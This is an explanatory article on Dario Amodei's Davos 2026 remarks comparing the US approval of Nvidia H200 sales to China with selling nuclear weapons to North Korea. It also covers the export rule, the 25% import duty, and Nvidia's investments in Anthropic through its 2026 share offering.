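# Dario Amodei's Criticism of Nvidia's Chip Sales to China at Davos, January 2026

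## Anthropic, Nvidia and the rule that let the H200 be sold to China

On 20 January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Bloomberg interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos that letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China was "crazy". He said it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026) reported the remarks the same day.

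The policy Amodei attacked was five days old. Since 2022 the US government had tried to keep the strongest AI chips out of China through export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. On 15 January 2026 a new Commerce Department rule made it possible to sell the H200 there. A 25% import duty took effect the same day, and the government collects it on each chip sold under the rule.

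### The two companies

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, develops the Claude family of AI models. Amodei founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Like its rivals, Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing power ("compute") to train and run its models, and Nvidia is one of the companies whose chips provide it.

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs the processors that much of the AI industry depends on. Other companies, mainly Taiwan's TSMC, manufacture them, and the 25% payment depends on this arrangement. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and is still its chief executive. The company was worth about $4.5 trillion in December 2025, according to *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* (Boak, 2025), which presents the H200 approval as a sign of Huang's close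 relationship with President Donald Trump. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

### What the chips do, and how they rank

An AI chip, or GPU (graphics processing unit, named for its original use in drawing video game images), is a processor that does many calculations at once. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and most of the computation in building or using one is multiplying large tables of numbers together.

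Developers train a model by having it predict each next word in a text, comparing the prediction with the actual word, and adjusting the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words, using thousands of chips wired together. Training time depends largely on how many calculations each chip can do per second.

Running a finished model, called inference, strains a different part of the chip. The model produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to fetch parameters from memory again. This often takes longer than the arithmetic. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that processing power usually limits training, while memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between memory and processor) usually limits inference. The institute is a Washington think tank,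 and its analysis is critical of the sales.

The H20 and the H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The H20 is a weakened version for the Chinese market, and the H200 is the best chip of the line. Blackwell is the next generation. In the table below, the H200 figures come from Nvidia's data sheet, and the H20 figures come from Tom's Hardware, a trade publication. The figures for the B200, a Blackwell chip, are Nvidia's specifications for eight-chip servers, divided by eight. Nvidia's headline speeds apply only when the chip can skip some of the multiplications by zero. The table gives the lower "dense" speed, without that shortcut, for calculations on 8-bit numbers.

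| | H20 | H200 | Blackwell B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second (trillions) | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |

The H200 does nearly seven times as many calculations per second as the H20, but its memory is only 20% faster. Moving from the H20 to the H200 would therefore give a Chinese developer a modest gain in running models and a very large gain in training them. The B200 calculates about 2.3 times as fast as the H200. It can also work with 4-bit numbers, which doubles its speed again, but the Institute for Progress knew of no leading company using this in large-scale training at the end of 2025.

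A chip one generation old is still useful in this industry. Of the 20 most powerful GPU clusters that the institute could document publicly in December 2025, 18 ran mainly on Hopper chips.

### From the first limits to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the export controls, first restricted Nvidia's leading AI chips in October 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the controls covered the A100 and H100, and that Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for China, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

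In 2023 the Bureau closed that gap with a test based on a chip's total processing performance, a single score for calculating power, and its performance density, which relates that score to the size of the chip. Slowing the links no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less calculating power but fast memory, so it trained models slowly but ran them very well. Because the rule limited only calculating power, it left inference largely unrestricted. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that one of the new chips for China was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models.

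Policy then changed direction several times within a year. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme intended partly to stop China from getting advanced chips through third countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule. It blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July, as Feith recounts in a paper for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. By August the Bureau had approved sales of the H20 and of the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

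Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the H20, and by December, according to the Institute for Progress, Chinese regulators had banned its import. Trump meanwhile refused to let a version of Blackwell go to China, which left the H200 as the strongest chip still under discussion.

### The H200 rule

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and elsewhere, and that the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies. Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, stayed off limits. Trump also wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America", and Reuters reported that the White House did not immediately answer questions about what he meant. It was also unclear who would count as an approved customer.

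Officials settled both points five weeks later, in separate documents. The first was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which the Bureau posted on 13 January and which took effect on 15 January. Officials had previously applied a presumption of denial to applications for export licences, the government's permission for particular controlled sales, for chips of this class. Some lawyers regard that standard as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under the new policy, officials weigh each application on its merits. Nvidia still needs a licence, which the government can refuse. The Bureau expected about 100 more applications a year.

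To qualify under the rule, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The performance score is the number of trillions of calculations the chip does per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8) and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a score of 36,000 (4,500 × 8) and a bandwidth of 8,000. AMD's MI325X, a competitor to the H200, is also below both limits, and AMD can apply on the same terms as Nvidia.

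The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule. A company therefore cannot use the new policy to design a chip for China that sits just under the ceilings, as Nvidia had done under earlier limits.

A buyer in China or Macau is eligible to buy the chips if it passes the checks attached to each licence. There is no list of approved customers. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users or purposes, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist, cannot take part in the sale.

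The Bureau kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so the policy does not help a Chinese firm equip a data centre in, say, Malaysia. It also kept the presumption for chips that reach China from a third country, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, an H200 for a customer in Shenzhen has to travel through the United States first.

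Exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States, counted from the chip's first commercial shipments there to the date of the application. The Bureau's introduction to the rule states the cap in quantities of product and the regulation states it in total processing performance, but the two are equivalent for a single model of chip. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could export up to 500,000. The cap rises with each American sale, and because the count starts at launch, a chip with a long sales record starts with a large allowance.

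The applicant must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The H200 and Blackwell come from the same family of TSMC production processes, and the Institute for Progress argues that they compete for much of the same memory and packaging capacity. The second promise is difficult to check from outside because whether an H200 for China displaces a Blackwell for an American customer depends on decisions inside Nvidia and its suppliers. The Bureau said it would "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant certifications, using methods of its choice.

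Under the regulation, an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before export, and may do so by testing a sample from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no financial stake in any party to the sale. It must confirm that the chips' processing performance, memory, memory bandwidth and speed of connections to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application. This would reveal an H200 more powerful than Nvidia had declared, but not what the buyer later does with it.

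The Bureau relies mostly on the customer for information about the chips' end use. The Chinese buyer has to describe its physical security and its procedures for screening its own clients. Screening matters because a cloud company can rent out a chip that never leaves its building. The applicant must therefore list any intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other countries, and must verify that a cloud provider will not give military users access to the chips. The provider also may not share the parameters of a model trained on the chips with a user whom the licence application did not disclose, unless the Bureau agrees.

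These terms are detailed and, as written, stricter than "approved customers" suggested. How well they work depends on enforcement inside China, where the United States has a poor record. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that the Bureau struggled to inspect licensed users there, and that Chinese industrial policy blurs the line between civilian and military organisations.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, defended the change in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release. He argued that controls should evolve with technology and that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

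### How the government collects its 25%

The Bureau's rule contains nothing about a payment. Trump addressed that in a separate proclamation on 14 January 2026, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The proclamation uses Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

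The 25% is legally a duty on imports into the United States, though news reports, including SiliconANGLE's, often described it as a cut of Nvidia's revenue from China. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. Nvidia brings it into the United States for the laboratory test, and a duty of 25% of the chip's value is due at the border. After the test, the chip leaves for China under its export licence. Customs authorities often refund duty on goods that an importer re-exports, which is known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out for these chips. On an H200 with a customs value of, say, $20,000, the government would keep $5,000.

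The proclamation applies to very few products. A chip is subject to the duty only if its processing performance and memory bandwidth both fall within one of two narrow ranges. The first, which covers the H200, is 14,000 to 17,500 in performance and 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second in bandwidth. The second is around 21,000 in performance and 6,000 gigabytes per second in bandwidth. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as its examples.

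Most American buyers of those chips don't have to pay the duty. Exemptions cover US data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer and industrial products and the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary can add more. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the duty as one on chips not intended for use in the United States. That is nearly right, though the duty might still apply to some domestic purchases. For example, the data-centre exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, so a smaller centre would have to qualify under another exemption.

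The payment on exports is arranged as a tax on imports because US law restricts direct charges on exports. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on exports from a state, and the main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, forbids fees "in connection with" an application for an export licence. Whether a tax on imports avoids these prohibitions is open to dispute, and the Congressional Research Service set out the arguments in March 2026.

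The case against the duty starts with its purpose. Section 232 allows a president to adjust imports, and the proclamation rested on a finding that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips. Taxing chips that enter the country only for a test on their way to China does little to reduce that dependence. The timing is also awkward, because Trump announced the 25% on 8 December, two weeks before the Commerce Secretary sent him the report that supplied the legal basis. If the chips would not have entered the country without the testing requirement, a court might well see the duty as a tax on their export or as a licence fee.

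Defenders can answer that the duty might also apply to some chips for domestic use, and that Nvidia could avoid it by having its China-bound chips made in the United States. Courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude under Section 232. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on licence fees.

A court may not rule on the duty for a long time, because the companies that pay it have little reason to challenge it. If Nvidia won, the government could stop granting the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026 over the arrangement, but they asked for access to company records and did not ask the court to strike it down.

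### China's first reaction

Trump wrote in December that he had told President Xi Jinping of his decision and that Xi had "responded positively". But the Chinese government was encouraging companies to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. On the day the Bureau posted its rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. A week later in Davos, Amodei objected to sales that Washington had authorised in principle and Beijing was discouraging. As late as 24 February, a Commerce Department official indicated that none had taken place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold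 Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

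## What Amodei said at Davos

The forum's annual meeting ran from 19 to 23 January 2026. Almost every conversation there was about AI or Trump, according to Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026). Reed Albergotti, a journalist at Semafor, thought Davos was hosting both a summit on Greenland, Venezuela and the world order, and a technology conference where people came to make deals. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's remarks belonged to both.

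Amodei made the remarks on Tuesday 20 January, in an on-stage interview with John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief. They talked for about 25 minutes, mostly about other subjects, such as how fast AI was improving, whether companies were buying too much computing power, and what would happen to jobs. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) was online by 12:20 UTC and led with a few short quotations. PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy': Anthropic's CEO takes a potshot at Nvidia* and Rude Vulture's *Dario Amodei Slams Trump-Era Policy Letting Nvidia Sell High-Speed Chips to China* quoted him at greater length, while Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026) summarised the whole conversation in order. None of these is an official transcript, and Stellar Moments misnames Anthropic's product Cowork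 as "Coachwork". But they agree closely on the chip passage, except about how one sentence ended.

### The question and the answer

The hardware news site Wccftech and TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO says NVIDIA is essentially selling nukes to North Korea* both presented the North Korea comparison as Amodei's reply to a question about the H200. According to Stellar Moments' summary, however, Micklethwait had asked more broadly whether China had fallen behind in AI. If that is right, Amodei brought up the chips himself.

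Amodei began by saying that Chinese models had never really caught up. He said DeepSeek's models, which had caused excitement a year earlier, were "very optimized for the benchmarks", the standard tests that developers use to compare models. He thought it was easy to tune a model to a fixed list of tests, so he preferred to judge by sales. He said Anthropic competes mainly with Google and OpenAI for corporate contracts and that he had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese model. This is weak evidence about quality, because a Western company may refuse even a good Chinese model over data security.

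Amodei attributed the gap to the embargo on chips, which he called "the thing that is holding them back and they've said it themselves." Yet Washington was proposing to send China processors only one generation old. SiliconANGLE quoted him as saying, "We are many years ahead of China in our ability to make chips," and concluding, "so I think it would be a big mistake to ship these chips."

Amodei described two American leads, one in AI models and one in chipmaking. He thought the chipmaking lead was longer and was the cause of the lead in models, and much of his argument depended on that causal link. Selling the H200 would give Chinese developers the one input they could not get at home.

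Amodei ended his argument with what the chips are for. He spoke of the "incredible national security implications" of building models that are "essentially cognition" and described a future "country of geniuses in the data center". He then said, "So I think this is crazy", and that it was "a bit like, I don't know, like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Most outlets removed the hesitations when they quoted the comparison.

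The cleaned-up versions sound more deliberate than he did. iAfrica also dropped "a bit", so that in its version selling the chips was "like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

### Which chief executives?

A more serious misunderstanding arose over which companies Amodei meant when he said in his answer that the "CEOs of these companies" were themselves saying "it's the embargo on chips that's holding us back". TechCrunch thought he meant chipmakers. Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos* did too, saying that Amodei questioned the claims of "chip industry leaders". Quartz thought he meant Chinese AI companies.

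Quartz was right, because Amodei had been talking about Chinese developers and their models, and "them" in the preceding sentence can only mean those developers. Rude Vulture and Stellar Moments, which both include the surrounding passage, also understood it that way. The sentence is easy to misread on its own because an embargo also holds back a chipmaker by reducing its sales.

The meaning of the sentence depends on who the speakers are. If they are chipmakers, Amodei is quoting their complaint to scoff at it, and Nvidia's chief executive is one of his targets. If they are the heads of Chinese AI companies, he is quoting an admission by competitors as evidence that the export controls work. This second reading leads naturally into the rest of his answer, that lifting the controls would be a mistake because they are holding China back.

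The admission has some value as evidence because Chinese executives have no obvious wish to flatter American policy. But they have other reasons to blame a chip shortage, since doing so excuses a weaker model and may help them win support from their own government. Amodei did not name any of the executives in the passage as quoted.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei had used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay mostly about the good that AI could do. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for, and each copy can work on a different problem. If one copy could do the work of a brilliant scientist, a large data centre would in effect hold a country of them, and the number of chips would determine how many it could run.

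At Davos, Amodei asked the audience to "imagine 100,000, 100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner". The second figure is a thousand times the first, so he was clearly not giving an estimate. TechRadar reported only the larger figure. In his next sentence, he said this population would be "under the control of one country or another", which was the point that mattered for export policy.

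The nuclear comparison therefore depends on a forecast of what AI models will be able to do, not on what they could do in early 2026. Amodei had told Micklethwait earlier in the interview that models might be smarter than humans at almost everything within one or two years, and that this was "pretty likely" within five. Chips that China bought in 2026 could still be running by then. Someone who expects such models in thirty years, or never, has much less reason to accept the comparison.

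### The Boeing half-sentence

After mentioning North Korea, Amodei went on to describe a boast, which outlets reported differently. Bloomberg's early report and SiliconANGLE ended the quotation at North Korea, and PC Gamer ended it at "and, you know, bragging". Rude Vulture quoted the boast as "Oh, yeah, but we made that". TweakTown and TechRadar both printed "bragging that Boeing made the casings" as if those were his exact words, while others put part of the ending in square brackets to show that they had supplied it.

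Amodei used the same image in another session at the forum and completed it there. The session, "The Day After AGI", was a conversation with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks.) Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, chaired it. She told Amodei that, as she understood it, the administration's case for the sales was that they would bind China into American supply chains.

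Amodei replied that this reasoning might suit telecoms equipment, where it could make sense to want data centres around the world to "have Nvidia chips instead of Huawei chips" (Huawei is Nvidia's main Chinese rival), but that AI was different. He likened the policy to a decision to "sell nuclear weapons to North Korea because that produces some profit for Boeing", after which Americans could tell themselves that "these cases were made by Boeing. The US is winning." The quotations come from the World Economic Forum's speech-recognition transcript, which may contain errors, but their meaning is clear.

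In the analogy, Boeing, the American aircraft and defence company, stands for Nvidia, and the boast stands for the Commerce Department's argument that such sales strengthen American technology. Amodei's point is that the maker's nationality is no reassurance once the buyer has the weapon. Reports that ended the quotation at "North Korea" conveyed his alarm but left out his direct answer to the government's case.

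### The government or Nvidia?

Amodei does not name Nvidia in any of the quotations about chips from the Bloomberg interview. He said it would be a mistake to ship "these chips" and called "this" crazy. Journalists differed on whom he was criticizing. SiliconANGLE's headline described Amodei as attacking Trump, Semafor applied "crazy" to both Nvidia and the administration, and TweakTown's headline described Nvidia as both selling and bragging.

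In his other answers, Amodei directed his criticism mainly at the government. Micklethwait asked whether Trump's adviser David Sacks was "basically arming the Chinese". Amodei declined to name anyone and called the policy "not well-advised". Later, when Micklethwait pressed him about not courting Trump, he said that Anthropic judged policies one by one. It agreed with the administration about energy and data centres and liked most of its AI Action Plan, but disagreed about selling chips to China and about proposals to stop American states from regulating AI.

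In Amodei's Boeing analogy, too, the United States sells the weapons and boasts, while Boeing makes the cases and takes the profit. At the session with Hassabis, he asked whether "we", meaning the United States, were going to sell the weapons.

But the analogy is unflattering to Boeing, its stand-in for Nvidia, and Nvidia does more than supply a part. Under the January rule, Nvidia has to apply for the licences, find the customers and ship the chips. An attack on the policy is therefore also an attack on business that Nvidia wanted, whether or not Amodei named the company. He did name it at the session with Hassabis, while describing the policy he was rejecting.

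### Chips as a way to buy time

In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei talked about which country would control powerful AI. In his session with Hassabis, he also talked about having enough time to make it safe, an argument missing from the published accounts of the Bloomberg interview.

Hassabis thought AGI might take five to ten years to arrive, and Amodei thought one or two, perhaps a little longer. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timetable because it would leave more time to deal with the dangers. Minton Beddoes replied that he could just slow down. Amodei answered that he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology "at a similar pace", and an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

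Amodei's solution to the race with China was to withhold chips, which the United States could do alone, without a treaty. He said the race would then be "between me and Demis [Hassabis]" rather than between America and China, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out. He called not selling chips one of the biggest things the country could do to gain time, and said that Washington had taken more aggressive steps against China that were much less effective.

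This argument is less common than the national security one, and it has some gaps. Amodei and Hassabis could not set the pace on their own, because OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were also competing and had not offered to slow down. The argument also depends on Chinese developers falling far enough behind without American chips that American companies would feel safe slowing down.

Amodei's remarks in his two appearances are also in some tension. He told Micklethwait that Chinese models had never really caught up, and told Minton Beddoes that America's adversaries were moving at a similar pace. Both can be true, because a country can stay well behind while advancing at the same speed. But the first remark suggests that American companies already have some room to slow down, and the second suggests that the controls have not slowed China very much.

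Analytics India Magazine conflated the two events and also quoted Amodei as telling Bloomberg that sending the chips "could help China catch up faster than people expect". The quote fits his views, but it does not appear in the longer quotations from the interview in PC Gamer or Rude Vulture, so it is safer not to rely on it.

He gave at least two more interviews in Davos that week. Axios highlighted his description, in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, of a "nightmare" in which ten million people, most of them in Silicon Valley, break away economically from everyone else. He also spoke to the business channel CNBC on 22 January. The description of that interview for Squawk Pod's *Davos 2026* (2026) focuses on competition and on Anthropic's corporate customers, who make up about 80% of its business. Neither summary mentions chips.

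### Hassabis on China

Hassabis described the competition differently, saying that China's technology was only months behind America's. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported his remarks alongside Amodei's nuclear comparison. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) later reported that in January he had estimated the gap at roughly six months for the most advanced models. He thought China was closer than many people expected and pointed to DeepSeek, whose results Amodei had attributed to tuning for tests.

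The two men differ partly because Hassabis was estimating how far behind the best Chinese models were, while Amodei was talking about contracts won and lost. Six months also means more to someone who believes, as Amodei told Micklethwait, that AI's abilities double every four to twelve months. At that rate, the Chinese models would be half to one and a half doublings behind.

Hassabis's figure still complicates Amodei's case. If China is many years behind in making chips but only six months behind in models, then either Chinese developers have found ways around the shortage or chips matter less than Amodei supposed. Amodei could reply that the six-month gap would close if the chips went on sale.

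Hassabis called for an international understanding on AI, with minimum safety standards for releasing new systems. He thought a slightly slower pace would be good if governments and companies could coordinate it. He did not comment on the chip sales during that exchange. After Amodei's remark about Boeing, Minton Beddoes moved on to the danger of AI systems that deceive people.

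## Nvidia's investment in Anthropic

Nine weeks before Amodei's interview in Davos, Nvidia agreed to buy a stake in his company. Anthropic (2025) announced the agreement on 18 November 2025, jointly with Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and would contract for up to one gigawatt more. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

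The announcement is not entirely clear about how these two purchases fit together. One passage describes the gigawatt as an addition to the Azure purchase, and another as Anthropic's initial commitment to Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* listed up to a gigawatt of capacity from Azure and a similar amount on Nvidia's chips. The most natural reading is that Anthropic promised Microsoft $30 billion and could then buy up to one more gigawatt of capacity on Nvidia systems. The $30 billion is a firm amount, while the gigawatt and both investments are maximums.

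Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems combine Nvidia's AI chips with its general-purpose processors. Three weeks later, Trump kept the Blackwell and Rubin generations off limits to China, so Anthropic was ordering hardware that its Chinese competitors could not legally import.

Nvidia and Anthropic also agreed to work together on engineering. Anthropic would adapt its models to run faster and more cheaply on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia would adapt future chips to Anthropic's needs. Software tuned for one make of AI chip usually runs badly on another, so engineers have to rewrite the routines that divide up the calculations and move data in and out of memory. Once they have done this for Nvidia's chips, Anthropic can more easily shift work to them, which gives Nvidia a reason to invest beyond any profit on the shares.

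Nvidia told its investors that Anthropic would run on Nvidia's infrastructure "for the first time". Anthropic used that phrase only about the technology partnership.

Huang that day praised Anthropic's "seminal work in AI safety" and said that Nvidia's engineers loved Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "We're increasingly going to be customers of each other."

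### Where the money goes

Some investors worry about deals in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Nvidia's deal with Anthropic only partly fits this pattern, and it involves Microsoft, which sells Anthropic computing capacity that runs on Nvidia chips.

Suppose Nvidia pays the full $10 billion for new Anthropic shares, and Anthropic spends all of it on Azure. Microsoft uses some of that money to buy the Nvidia systems it needs to provide the capacity. If half of the money eventually pays for Nvidia equipment (a figure chosen for simple arithmetic), Nvidia gets $5 billion back as sales and still owns the shares. The other $5 billion goes to buildings, electricity, staff, other suppliers and Microsoft's profit.

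On the same assumption, the $30 billion Azure contract would bring Nvidia $15 billion in sales, which is more than it promised to invest. But Nvidia and Microsoft together promised at most $15 billion, half the cost of the contract, and Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors. The financing is therefore only partly circular, and the arrangement fails if Anthropic cannot sell enough of its product.

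22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, put recent deals for Vera Rubin capacity at about $16 million per megawatt per year. At that price, a gigawatt would cost about $16 billion a year, and Nvidia's entire $10 billion investment would pay for about seven and a half months of it.

Nvidia's shareholders face the risk that the investment makes demand look stronger than it is. If Anthropic failed, Nvidia would also lose both a customer and the value of its stake. However, the sum was small for Nvidia, which had revenue of $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025. At that rate, $10 billion was about 16 days of revenue. Anthropic could also choose between several makes of chip, and the investment may have won Nvidia orders that would otherwise have gone to Google or Amazon.

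A later agreement between Anthropic and the chip company Broadcom is much more directly circular. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and accepts interest-bearing notes for up to $42 billion of the rent. Anthropic cannot draw that money as cash. The November announcement does not tie Nvidia's investment to chip purchases in this way.

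### Anthropic's other chip suppliers

Much of Anthropic's computing runs on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which do the same job as GPUs but have different designs. TechCrunch's report on Davos said that Nvidia alone supplies Anthropic's GPUs, which was roughly right in January 2026 but gives the wrong impression because it leaves out these other chips. The November announcement described Amazon as Anthropic's "primary cloud provider and training partner".

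Anthropic (2026) publicly filed the documents for its share offering on 26 October 2026. They show contracts for TPUs and GPUs worth about $800 billion, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Almost all of that spending is still to come, since Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion.

The table below lists some of the largest commitments. The Amazon figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The Google figure comes from *Adding it Up* (2026), an issue of the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, and the Broadcom and Microsoft figures come from a later issue, *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026).

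| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Main type of chip |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion over five years | Google TPU |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Google TPU |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Amazon Trainium |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion, to June 2033 | Nvidia |

Broadcom appears beside Google's chip because it helps Google design and build TPUs. The commitments to Broadcom, Google and Amazon total about $357 billion, more than seven times the commitment to Microsoft. The comparison is rough because Amazon and Google also rent out Nvidia's GPUs, and the contracts in the table make up only about half of the $800 billion.

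22V Research expects Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing to peak in 2027, and expects Broadcom chips to provide more than 70% of that computing by the end of the decade.

TechCrunch's claim has also aged. In July 2026 Anthropic signed a hardware supply agreement with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs.

Anthropic depends on Nvidia less than most AI companies do, but it could not easily do without Nvidia's chips, because computing capacity is scarce and a data centre built for one system takes time to convert. Nvidia would find it hard to use this dependence to pressure Anthropic. Much of Anthropic's Nvidia capacity comes through Microsoft and other cloud companies, so Nvidia would have to restrict how its own customers use chips they have already bought.

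### Huang's remark in March 2026

On 4 March 2026, six weeks after Davos, Huang told a Morgan Stanley technology conference in San Francisco that Nvidia's recent investments in Anthropic and OpenAI would probably be its last in either company. He said both expected to go public later in the year, which would end the opportunity to invest.

TechCrunch doubted this explanation. In a report reproduced at length in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Is Pulling Back From OpenAI and Anthropic*, it said that investors often keep buying shares in a private company until shortly before it goes public. It suggested other possible reasons, including the circular nature of the deals and Amodei's comparison with North Korea, and thought Nvidia was probably leaving a situation that had become too complicated. Asked for comment, an Nvidia spokesman referred TechCrunch to an earlier statement by Huang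 that the company invests to expand its "ecosystem reach".

TechCrunch was right that Huang's reason was thin, but it offered no evidence that Davos had caused the decision, and two facts count against it. Huang spoke about OpenAI in the same terms, which Amodei's remarks cannot explain. Nvidia had also put money into Anthropic after Davos. On 12 February, Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round that valued it at $380 billion, and said the round included part of the investments that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised in November. Amodei's remarks may still have annoyed Huang.

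### Nvidia invests again

Huang was wrong to predict that Anthropic's share offering would end Nvidia's chances to invest. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic was in talks for Nvidia to become an anchor investor in the offering, a large buyer whose early commitment reassures others. One source said Nvidia was considering investing up to $10 billion, according to *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by The Straits Times.

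Nvidia committed the $10 billion to a private placement, a sale of shares to chosen buyers alongside the public offering. It was one of seven suppliers that together promised $26 billion. Google also promised $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each, and an arm of TSMC $500 million.

Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive about a week before Anthropic's listing, after a scandal over his personal conduct. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s $10bn bet on Anthropic IPO, and chip guarantees behind AI borrowings* (2026) noted that his exit drew attention to Nvidia's pledge to invest. In *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO just got harder after Jensen Huang’s dramatic exit* (Garfinkle, 2026), investors said that Anthropic's business was intact, although the wider AI market was under strain. Nvidia kept its pledge, and the final prospectus of 19 November 2026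 shows it taking $10 billion of shares at $83 each, the same price the public paid.

Anthropic's commercial commitment to Microsoft under the partnership also grew, from $30 billion in November 2025 to at least $47.2 billion a year later. This suggests there was no lasting breach between Anthropic and Nvidia, though Nvidia is involved only as Microsoft's supplier.

### How much of Anthropic Nvidia owns

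At $83 a share, Nvidia's $10 billion bought about 120.5 million shares. Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares after the offering, so this purchase amounts to 0.91% of the company. That would fall to about 0.66% if Anthropic issued all the additional shares provided for in its employee plans and other agreements.

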